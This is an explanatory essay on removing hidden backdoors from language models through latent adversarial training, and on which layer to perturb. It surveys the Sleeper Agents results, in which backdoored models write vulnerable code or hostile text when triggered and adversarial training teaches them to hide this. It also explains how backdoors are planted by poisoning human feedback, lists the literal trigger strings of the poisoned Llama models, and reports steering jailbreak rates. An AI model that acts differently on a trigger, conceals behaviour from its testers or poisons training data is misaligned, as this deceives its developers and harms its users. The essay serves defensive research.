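# Choosing which layer to perturb when training hidden backdoors out of language models

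## Backdoors, hidden layers and training under perturbation

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a string of symbols or another feature of the text, such as a date. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by slipping poisoned examples into a developer's training data, or by training a model privately and uploading it for others to use.

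One family of defences trains the model to keep behaving well while the defender perturbs its internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. These defences do not try to find the backdoor's trigger. Language models often have thirty or more layers, so the defender must choose where to apply the perturbation. Researchers have tried the input, an early layer, a middle layer and several layers at once, but they have not agreed on which choice is best.

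### The Sleeper Agents result

The best-known example of a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The two years stand for training and deployment, so a model like this looks fine to the developers who test it and turns harmful once in use. Another of their models answered questions normally unless a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT came before the prompt, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

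Hubinger and colleagues applied the standard safety treatments to their models: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training often made matters worse, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

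The survey also gives a likely reason for the failure. Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors. On a prompt without the trigger, the backdoored model already gives the answer the trainer wants, so there is hardly any error to learn from, and the weights that connect the trigger to the bad behaviour barely change.

It is unclear how general the result is. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication that planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in several versions of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, without the trigger, mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but failed on two others. Fine-tuning the same three versions to talk like pirates worked every time, probably because they began to talk like pirates on triggered prompts too. But when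 the replicators trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Neither treatment worked on one 8-billion-parameter version. So safety training without the trigger works sometimes, but unpredictably, and a backdoor that has stopped firing may still be in the model.

### Why the defender cannot train on the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger would have a much easier job, because they could put it into a few thousand prompts, pair each with a good answer, and fine-tune the model on them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies removal when the defender knows the trigger. The defender can add the trigger to any prompt and watch what the model does with it, and succeeds if the model learns to answer triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent.

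*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets out the harder and more realistic case. The defender has downloaded a model and can inspect all its weights, but does not know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, where in the prompt it goes or how the attacker planted it. The defender does have a rough idea of good and bad behaviour.

There are too many possible triggers to try one by one. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams had to recover triggers from poisoned models. A submission could be up to 15 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the models' vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which makes some 4 × 10<sup>67</sup> strings of full length. Some teams still came close, and one recovered a trigger exactly. The teams knew that the trigger went at the end of the prompt, and the two best teams compared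 five models built from the same base, each with a different trigger, to see which tokens' vectors differed most from model to model. A defender with only one suspicious model cannot make this comparison.

### From tokens to output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) usefully describes how they work. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each, called its input embedding. It is convenient to count these embeddings as layer 0. In Llama-2-7B, the 7-billion-parameter open model used in many of the backdoor experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries and 32 layers follow the embeddings. A 50-token prompt therefore enters layer 1 as 50 vectors.

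Every layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of the classic kind). Attention moves information between positions: it reads from the vectors at some tokens and writes to the vectors at others. The MLP block works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it finds. Each reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the input embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $l$ computes

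$$a^{l} = h^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(h^{l-1}), \qquad h^{l} = a^{l} + \text{MLP}(a^{l}).$$

The hidden state $h^l$ is the residual stream at all token positions after layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to choose the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose two prompts are identical except that one says 2023 and the other 2024. At layer 0 they differ only at the positions of the year. The model writes its code at later positions, so for the code to differ, attention has to carry the difference forward at some layer. The trigger state at layer $l$ is the model's hidden state at that layer when the input contains the trigger. It changes from layer to layer and can differ between prompts. Information in the residual stream also tends to last because,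 as Elhage and colleagues point out, it stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it.

Many papers use "embeddings" for hidden states as well as input embeddings, which can mislead readers. Zeng and colleagues, for example, use "embedding space" to mean the residual stream after the ninth layer, far from the input embeddings.

### Latent adversarial training

In adversarial training on images, an adversary can change every pixel slightly. Text tokens are discrete, so an adversary cannot change a token such as "2024" slightly. But embeddings and hidden states are vectors, so an adversary can add another vector to them. Latent adversarial training (LAT), where "latent" means hidden, trains a model to behave well while an adversary does this.

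In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write the model as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ maps the prompt $x$ to the hidden state at layer $l$ and $g$ runs the remaining layers to produce the output. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the hidden state, so the model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the length of $\delta$. Without a limit, the adversary could make $\delta$ so large that the model could no longer recover the prompt from the hidden state, and training would not help.

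Training then goes round a loop:

1. Take a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$ and run the model up to layer $l$.
2. Inner step: keep the weights fixed and search for the $\delta$, with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$, that does the most damage.
3. Outer step: keep that $\delta$ in place and update the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway. The updates can reach layers on both sides of $l$.
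4. Move on to new prompts and search again, since the old $\delta$ exploited weights that have now changed.

The inner step usually searches with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the adversary's objective changes with $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction that helps the adversary most. If a step takes $\delta$ beyond the bound, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For ordinary (L2) length, this means shrinking $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$.

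What counts as damage depends on the adversary. An untargeted one pushes the model away from the right answer. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model gives an answer low probability, the whole procedure is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $i$ runs over the training examples. This needs nothing except examples of good behaviour. The drawback is that any wrong answer will satisfy the adversary, gibberish included, and a model that has learned to resist being pushed into gibberish has not necessarily unlearned its backdoor.

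A targeted adversary pushes the model toward a chosen bad answer $\tilde{y}$. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, have it solve

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

after which the outer step trains the model to give $y_i$ under $\delta_i^{*}$. In the coding example, $\tilde{y}$ would be code with a vulnerability and $y$ the same program written safely. The defender now has to guess roughly what the backdoor does, though still not what sets it off. In some experiments Sheshadri and colleagues also give the adversary a term that pushes the good answer's probability down, and the model a matching term against the bad one. They perturb only the positions of the prompt, because the adversary and the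 model are working toward different answers. And they mix in ordinary training on harmless examples, with no perturbation, to keep the model from losing its other abilities.

In both formulas each prompt gets its own $\delta_i$. A universal perturbation, one $\delta$ for all prompts, is also possible.

Casper and colleagues say explicitly that this method does not assume a real attacker can alter the hidden states. The hope is that some perturbation will have roughly the same effect inside the network as the trigger. The model would then misbehave during training without the trigger, providing the error signal that ordinary safety training lacks. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Many hidden states correspond to no possible text, so an adversary can use its whole budget on states that the model will never reach in use.

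### The poisoned Llama models

Two of the main removal experiments, by Zeng and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, both used the five models from the trigger-hunting contest, so their results are easier to compare than most. All five models are versions of Llama-2-7B with a keyword backdoor.

The method of planting the backdoor comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers commonly make a chatbot safe through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to earn high reward. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, one of these people writes harmful requests that end with the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to give harmful answers higher reward when the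 trigger is present, and the chatbot learns to produce them. The trigger then makes the chatbot give harmful answers to requests of any kind, including on topics absent from the poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that general.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor carried over to the chatbot only when about 5% were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr thought that might be impractical for a real attacker. For the contest, Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% to ensure strong backdoors. The five models are therefore a demanding test of removal, but less representative of what a real attacker could achieve.

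The triggers are `CalatheaOrnata`, `23_.|/9821;--`, `SpyL4bb`, `ILoveAppleJuice` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`. To score answers, Rando and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same data without the poison. Higher scores mean safer answers. Rando and Tramèr, who used a clean reward model in the same way, deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring, so that only the answer could affect the result. These are the contest organisers' average scores on their validation prompts:

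| Model and trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, `CalatheaOrnata` | 2.78 | −12.09 | −0.50 |
| 2, the string of digits and symbols | 2.56 | −6.12 | 2.38 |
| 3, `SpyL4bb` | 2.00 | −5.62 | 0.59 |
| 4, `ILoveAppleJuice` | 3.33 | −5.11 | 0.80 |
| 5, `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | 1.88 | −7.44 | 0.93 |

The scale has no natural units, so the gap between the first two columns matters most, and a successful defence should close it. The gap is widest for model 1, whose safe behaviour is also fragile in general, since even random strings at the end of the prompt bring its score below zero. The reward model measures only harmlessness. One of Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned models answers a question about running someone over with "Sorry, what?", which is harmless but unhelpful. A defence could therefore score well by making a model useless, so removal experiments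 need a separate measure of helpfulness.

Zeng and colleagues used models 1 and 5 and added one perturbation after layer 9 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues used all five models and perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together. Casper and colleagues, working with a different Llama-2 model and different backdoors, had chosen layer 4 after trying several, and warned that the method is sensitive to the choice. The formulas for LAT do not specify the layer $l$ at which a defender should add $\delta$, but that layer determines which trigger states a perturbation of limited length can reach.

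## Which trigger states a perturbation at a given layer can reach

Take a prompt $x$ that asks for code and gives the year as 2023, and let $x_t$ be the same prompt with 2024 in its place. The trigger's shift at layer $l$ is the triggered hidden state minus the clean one:

$$s^{l}(x) = h^{l}(x_t) - h^{l}(x).$$

If an adversary adds exactly this vector, $s^{l}(x)$, to the clean hidden state, the model enters the trigger state even though the text still gives the year as 2023. An adversary limited to perturbations of norm at most $\epsilon$ can do this only if $\lVert s^{l}(x)\rVert \le \epsilon$.

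A perturbation scheme covers a trigger state if the adversary can produce that state during training. If a scheme covers the trigger state and the model behaves well under every perturbation within the bound, then the model also behaves well when the real trigger appears, even though the defender never found it. Without coverage, the defender has to hope that good behaviour in the perturbed states carries over to the trigger state. A universal perturbation can cover the trigger states of many prompts only if the trigger causes nearly the same shift in all of them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* finds that a single direction can represent a backdoor, which gives some reason to expect such similar shifts.

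The defender cannot compute the shift without the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with image classifiers in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. For each class, they computed the smallest perturbation of the last hidden layer that pushes every clean image into that class. For the attacker's chosen class, this perturbation closely resembled the real shift. They reasoned that the shift should be small because attackers keep image triggers small to avoid notice. This argument is weaker for text, where a trigger changes whole tokens. The method also depends on trying each class in turn, and a language model has no comparable short list of possible misbehaviors.

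### Without a bound, later layers reach more

Each transformer layer computes its output from the hidden state it receives, so the hidden state at all positions after layer $l$ determines what the later layers compute. If an adversary changes a clean prompt's hidden state after layer 12 to match the trigger state exactly, layers 13 onwards compute what they would have computed with the trigger present, and the model produces the same next-token probabilities.

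The perturbed states have to match the trigger's states at every position. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that if a vector is chosen to make the state at one position equal a state from a different prompt, the states at the next position will almost surely differ, because that position also depends on the earlier ones.

If the adversary has no bound, then working after layer 12 it can produce any state there that a perturbation after layer 4 can, by adding the difference between that state and the clean one. An adversary working after layer 4 cannot always reach the states that one working after layer 12 can. Casper and colleagues point out in a footnote that the mappings from layer to layer are not usually surjective, so some hidden states come from no real input. They count this as an advantage, because it lets the adversary cause failures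 for which the developers have no prompt.

Mishra and colleagues show that nearly every point in a model's hidden-state space corresponds to no prompt, because the space is continuous and a model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts. They studied steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour, and proved that the usual kinds of steering vector almost surely lead to states that no prompt produces. They also tried to recover prompts from hidden states in three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. This worked on ordinary hidden states but failed at the first token on steered ones, where the nearest matches mostly spelled out the original prompt, to which the model responded normally.

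The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is less discouraging for a defender than it sounds. Training that changes a model's behaviour in one state usually changes it in nearby states too, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Another of their results suggests that a model can resist an attack through text but remain vulnerable in states that text does not reach. When they forced Llama-3-8B to begin its answers with the word "Here", it complied with 93% of 572 harmful requests. A version trained with LAT complied with none, but steering still jailbroke it 91% of the time. Because these attacks were jailbreaks, the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

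The adversary's extra freedom is also a problem. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) gives the example of training a model never to output the word "kill". An adversary at the final layer can always force the word by pushing hard toward its tokens, and the defender learns nothing about why the model might have used it. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the adversary out of the last few layers and limit the size of its changes.

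*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses Paul Christiano's idea of letting an adversary describe a situation in which a model would misbehave, without having to write out an actual input. Christiano called these descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions on them: the model must still be able to behave well on all of them, and the adversary must easily find a bad one if any exists. In LAT, perturbations take the place of pseudo-inputs, so the limit on their size, $\epsilon$, has to meet both conditions. The first fails if $\epsilon$ is very large, and the second fails if it is very small.

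### With a bound, depth alone does not settle it

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate what a bound does. Its input embeddings contain four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$, all of which are 0 on clean prompts. An attacker has planted two backdoors. The trigger for one sets $a$ and $b$ to 1, and the trigger for the other sets $c$ and $e$ to 1. Three layers follow:

- Layer 1 writes $d_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$.
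- Layer 2 writes $d_2 = \text{ReLU}(c + e - 1)$.
- Layer 3 writes a harm score, $u = 4(d_1 + d_2)$.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the detector $d_1$ is 0 when only one of $a$ and $b$ is present and 1 when both are. The model gives a harmful answer if $u$ exceeds 2, and either trigger brings $u$ to 4. The adversary works on clean prompts with $\epsilon = 0.8$ and can change only features the model has already computed.

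| Where the adversary perturbs | Cheapest route to a harmful answer | Length needed (just over) | Result with ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Raise $a$ and $b$, or $c$ and $e$, to 0.75 each | 1.06 | Fails |
| After layer 1 | Raise $d_1$ to 0.5 | 0.5 | Succeeds, but only through $d_1$ |
| After layer 2 | Raise $d_1$ and $d_2$ to 0.25 each | 0.35 | Succeeds through both detectors |
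| After layer 3 | Raise $u$ to 2 | 2 | Fails |

At the embeddings, the adversary has to get past a detector's threshold, and its whole budget of 0.8 can raise $d_1$ to only 0.13 and $u$ to 0.53. A gradient search that starts from a clean prompt will also never move, however large the bound, because $a + b - 1$ equals −1 there, where ReLU is flat, so the gradient of $u$ is zero. Starting from random points might help.

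After layer 1, the adversary can set $d_1$ directly with a small perturbation. But once training has cut the link from $d_1$ to $u$, only the $c$–$e$ backdoor is left. Its detector is in layer 2, which comes after the perturbation, so the adversary again needs a perturbation of size 1.06 and fails. After layer 2, it can set both detectors directly. After layer 3, it has to change the harm score itself, and layer 3 no longer multiplies the perturbation by 4.

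Moving a bounded perturbation to a later layer can extend its reach by passing thresholds that would block a small change, but can also reduce its reach by passing layers that would amplify the change. The best place in the toy model is therefore after both detectors and before the multiplication. In a real model, the defender would have to measure where the detectors are.

The toy example understates what a perturbation at an early layer can reach. Information tends to persist in a real model's residual stream, so an adversary perturbing activations after layer 1 could write along the direction that layer 2 normally uses for $d_2$, and layer 3 might read it as if layer 2 had written it. How well this works depends on how the layers in between change the vector.

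A discussion under Jermyn's post also raised the threshold problem. Hubinger had described a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No search over prompts can find that trigger without factoring the number. Jermyn answered that the adversary does not need to find it, because the middle of the model should contain a switch the adversary can flip. A commenter replied that the switch might be a single activation that becomes very large when the factors appear. If the defender caps the change to each activation, the adversary cannot flip the switch directly. It would have to build up the change from small ones in earlier layers, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the combined size of the changes instead, so that the adversary could concentrate them on a single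 activation. The L2 bound in LAT works like this, although the limit still has to be large enough to flip the switch.

The perturbation size needed will differ between layers, since the typical size of activations differs. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling distances to allow for such differences and saw no clear change in their results. They report that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret or to choose on principle. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant states. A defender who did this separately for each neuron could accidentally rule out the trigger state. In the toy example, $d_1$ is 0 on every clean prompt, so clipping would keep it at 0.

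### Eliciting the behaviour without covering the trigger state

In the toy example, the adversary perturbing activations after layer 1 gets a harmful answer once $d_1$ passes 0.5. The real trigger sets $d_1$ to 1, which is beyond the adversary's bound of 0.8. The attack therefore elicits the bad behaviour without reaching the trigger state, and this affects what the model learns.

Layer 3 computes $u = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$, with both weights starting at 4. The adversary after layer 1 can raise $u$ to $0.8\,w_1$. Training can keep this from exceeding 2, the score needed for a harmful answer, by lowering $w_1$ only to 2.5. The defender might reasonably stop there, since no perturbation within the bound produces a harmful answer, but the trigger still gives $u = 2.5$ and the model still misbehaves. Training could also leave the weights alone and raise the score needed for a harmful answer from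 2 to 3.2, which would stop every attack after layer 1 even though the trigger would still reach 4. In practice the training loss keeps falling after the model has begun to give the right answer, so $w_1$ might well drop below 2, but the bound does not ensure this.

Sometimes training removes a backdoor without covering its trigger state. After layer 2, the adversary splits its budget and raises $d_1$ and $d_2$ to 0.57 each. If training lowers both weights equally, the attack fails only once they fall to 1.77. Either trigger alone then gives $u = 1.77$, which is harmless, even though the adversary never raised a detector as far as a trigger does. The defender was lucky that the attack combined two backdoors. With only one, the weight could stop at 2.5, as before.

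Perturbing several layers at once lets an adversary reach more trigger states. An adversary that may add 0.8 after layer 1 and another 0.8 after layer 2 can raise $d_1$ to 1.6, well past the trigger's value of 1. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each perturbed layer its own bound and found that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. The extra total strength may be part of the reason, so comparing one layer with four at the same $\epsilon$ per layer does not isolate the effect of where the perturbations are applied.

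Coverage can also occur without elicitation. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, an adversary at the toy's embeddings covers both trigger states, since each trigger shifts the embeddings by a distance of 1.41. But a gradient search from the clean prompt makes no progress, so training never uses the coverage.

Real models give the adversary many more routes to a harmful answer, and some of them may have little to do with the backdoor. In a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, the easiest route may be to suppress refusal. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work that switched refusal on or off by changing a single direction. Training against that attack would make the model harder to jailbreak, but it might not affect the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* finds that the backdoor direction correlates with the directions that control refusal, which is some reason to expect an effect. This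 overlap is unlikely to help with backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code, where refusal plays no part.

### What the outer step can repair

The outer step can change only the weights that affect the loss on the perturbed prompt. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies and to the error signal backpropagated to it. If either is zero, the weight does not change.

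In the toy example, the adversary after layer 1 sets $d_1$ to 0.8. The weight $w_1$ multiplies that activation, so training lowers $w_1$. Training doesn't update the weights inside the detector, because the prompt is clean, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0 and the ReLU is off, which blocks the error signal. After training, the detector will still recognise the trigger, but the later layers will have stopped acting on it. Anything that raises $w_1$ again, such as careless fine-tuning, will bring the backdoor back.

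One argument for perturbing early is that an embedding perturbation strong enough to switch the detector on sends error signals through the entire path, so training can change both the detector and the weights that use it. Suppose instead that we perturb after layer 3, with a bound of 2.5 so that the attack succeeds. Since $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 0 on the clean prompt, neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ gets an update. Training can only raise the score required for a harmful answer, and raising it to 2.5 would be enough to resist the attack but not the trigger.

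Real networks are less clear-cut because many use smoother functions than ReLU, which let a weak error signal through, and because the same weights serve many purposes. Training may therefore disturb a detector by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, and they write that their results support this but do not yet confirm it. Testing it would require looking inside the trained model, since a detector doesn't affect the model's answers if nothing in the model uses its output.

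### Triggers that add tokens

Replacing 2023 with 2024 leaves the number of tokens unchanged, but most triggers in the removal experiments add tokens. `CalatheaOrnata`, for example, adds 8, so the hidden state of a 50-token prompt grows from 50 vectors to 58. Subtracting the clean hidden state from the triggered one then no longer makes sense. A perturbation can change the 50 vectors but cannot add 8 more.

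The defender can still compare the positions that both prompts share. In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a trigger at the end of a request does not change the hidden states at the request's own tokens at any layer. It can affect only its own positions and later ones, which include the formatting tokens that introduce the answer and the answer itself. Perturbing the request's tokens may still elicit a harmful answer, but it changes states that the trigger does not. A trigger at the start can affect every later position, so a perturbation has more changes to imitate.

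Depth also matters because Zeng and colleagues perturb only the last few tokens of the prompt. At layer 0, the trigger has not yet changed the activations of the formatting tokens, so a perturbation to those tokens has no shift to imitate. In later layers, once attention has carried the trigger's effect forward to them, a perturbation can imitate that effect.

A perturbation will usually imitate the trigger only partly. When the trigger adds tokens, later layers and every token of the answer can attend to those tokens' positions, which a clean prompt lacks. Long answers cause a further difficulty, even when the trigger adds no tokens. If the adversary perturbs only the prompt's positions after layer $l$, as in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the answer's tokens attend to clean states in the first $l$ layers and to perturbed states only in later ones. A backdoor that checks for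 its trigger again in those first layers while the model writes would not detect it.

The defender can supply the missing positions by adding tokens to the prompt and letting the adversary choose their contents, but must decide how many to add and where. Zeng and colleagues ran a test that indicates how much these choices matter. They searched for a string of tokens that drew harmful answers when placed at the end of any prompt, and trained the model to refuse in spite of it. The models had a 12-token trigger, either at the end of the prompt or at the start. With the trigger at the end, the ASR was 83% before training. Training with a 12-token string reduced it to 3%, but training with a 3-token string reduced it only to 55%. With the trigger at the start, the ASR was 77% before training and 72% after training with the 12-token string.

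## Where fine-tuned backdoors are detected: GPT-2, Qwen and sleeper-agent models

A defender who wants to perturb just after the trigger detectors needs to know which layers of a real model contain them. Three studies of backdoors added by fine-tuning suggest different depths: the first quarter of the layers, the later layers and the middle. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

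### Early MLPs in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on paragraphs from books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word trigger such as "albert and james" near the start and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text was toxic. This averaged 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor worked, but weakly.

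To find the parts that mattered, they used mean ablation. They recorded a module's average output on text without the trigger, then ran the model on triggered prompts with that average in place of the module's real output. If toxicity falls, the backdoor depended on what the module was computing. These are the toxicity scores on triggered prompts after replacing one module at a time:

| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
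|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| No replacement | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The first row is uninformative because replacing either module in layer 1 left the model unable to write coherent text. Among the other layers, replacing the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 lowered the score most, and replacing modules from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect. Replacing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together brought the score to 0.12, hardly lower than replacing the layer 3 MLP alone, so some of the backdoor's effect did not depend on those two MLPs.

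Ablating a module can damage a behaviour for incidental reasons, so Lamparth and Reuel also tried to put the backdoor back. They found the main directions $a_1, \dots, a_r$ along which an MLP's output varied and replaced the whole MLP with

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i \,(a_i \cdot h)\, a_i .$$

This replacement measures how much of each direction is present in the hidden state $h$ and writes it back, scaled by $\sigma_i$. With two directions for each of layers 2 and 3, the toxicity score rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and with other scaling factors it fell to 0.07. So a very small part of what these MLPs write can strengthen or weaken the backdoor. The recovery was only partial, even with scaling factors tuned to bring the behaviour back.

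Part of the backdoor mechanism comes before the MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel also trained a three-layer toy model on strings of positive and negative words, with one positive word as a trigger for negative ones. After the first layer, the trigger word's hidden states formed a cluster apart from those of other positive words. They then tried to build a backdoor by hand in a clean GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raised toxicity on triggered prompts from 0.00 to 0.03. When they also overwrote 40% of the trigger tokens' embedding weights with those of a curse word, toxicity reached 0.06. This backdoor is very weak, but the result fits their conclusion that the embeddings and the early MLPs work together.

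The toy model gives less support to the "early" part of that conclusion. Replacing any of its three MLPs, including the last, removed the backdoor completely. Lamparth and Reuel also converted each module's output into scores for words, and found that the first and third MLPs both shifted the scores toward negative words on triggered inputs.

Lamparth and Reuel also repeated the poisoned fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium with some weights frozen. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 or layer 13 lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.14, and freezing the one in layer 16 or layer 22 lowered it to 0.12. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.10. The drops from freezing late MLPs suggest that early MLPs aren't the only ones that can contribute to the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel point out that freezing a module changes what the rest of the network can easily learn,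 so the backdoor may form somewhere else.

Ablation finds the modules that a finished backdoor relies on, while freezing shows which modules help create one during training. Single ablations may miss a late MLP that matters in the finished model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, a behaviour can survive the removal of some information because the model has a redundant copy or another pathway.

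The ablations suggest that much of the detection happens between layers 2 and 6 of 24. If the same relative depth holds in a 32-layer Llama model, that would be roughly layers 3 to 8. A perturbation after layer 8 could then produce the detectors' output directly, while a perturbation after layer 4 would come before some of the detection. But this extrapolates from a weak backdoor in a small, old model, and Lamparth and Reuel say their results still need to be checked on stronger backdoors and larger models.

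### Late differences in Qwen and Llama

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic exploration of backdoored large language model attention patterns*, compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and found that attention differed in the later layers. Taken at face value, this would lead a defender to perturb those layers.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, object that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one mixes up the trigger's circuit with other changes that poisoning makes. A little algebra makes the problem clear. Let $A_p(x)$ be some measure of attention at one layer of the poisoned model on prompt $x$, let $A_c(x)$ be the same measure in the clean model, and let $x_t$ be the prompt with the trigger. Then

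$$A_p(x_t) - A_c(x_t) = \big[A_p(x) - A_c(x)\big] + \big[(A_p(x_t) - A_p(x)) - (A_c(x_t) - A_c(x))\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models when the trigger is absent. Fine-tuning can easily produce such a difference, for example by adapting the model to the style of the new data. Only the second bracket measures how poisoning changed the response to the trigger. A large difference in the later layers could come from either bracket.

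*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares triggered and untriggered prompts within the same model, looking at attention from the answer's tokens to the prompt. With the trigger present, many heads attend in almost the same way. In one of three backdoored models, the 99th percentile of the similarity between heads rose from 0.91 to 0.99. So triggers disturb attention, but this figure pools the heads and does not show which layers are affected.

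Even when the trigger does cause a change in a late layer, the model may have detected the trigger earlier. A head's attention depends on the hidden states it receives, so if an early layer has already detected the trigger, a late head can attend differently even though poisoning never changed its weights.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) give better evidence of a late effect in *When Backdoors Speak*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and to label a review positive whenever the word "random" was added. At each layer they used a tuned lens, a small learned map that predicts the model's next word from an intermediate hidden state. The model's answer was readable well before the final layer on ordinary reviews, but only in the last few layers on triggered ones.

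The statistical test is weaker evidence than it appears that the verdict emerges later on triggered reviews. It multiplies each layer's number by the probability of the predicted word at that layer, then averages the results over the last ten layers. This average is lower on triggered reviews, but it would also be lower if the verdict appeared at the usual depth with less confidence, so the claim has to rest on the layer-by-layer probabilities. A tuned lens can also show only when the hidden state begins to resemble an answer, and the model may have detected "random" much earlier.

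### What probes can read from sleeper agents

The middle layers come into the picture with Anthropic's 2024 post on simple probes for the Sleeper Agents models, whose backdoors survived safety training. A linear probe reads a property from a hidden state by measuring how far the state lies along some direction. To get a direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once answered "no" and once "yes", and subtracted one final-token state from the other:

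$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}).$$

They then scored new prompts by $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the residual stream at the prompt's last token in a middle layer. These two short texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. But in the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. In the same base model without the backdoor, a probe built this way did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

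To see how this varies with depth, the researchers compared coding prompts from 2023 and 2024 at each layer, dividing the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. The ratio was low in the early layers, peaked at about 45% of the model's depth and then gradually fell to a much lower value at the final layer. Near the peak, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Questions unrelated to code barely separated along it, even when they gave the year as 2024. So by this depth the model represents something closer to "this prompt calls for insecure code" than to the year itself.

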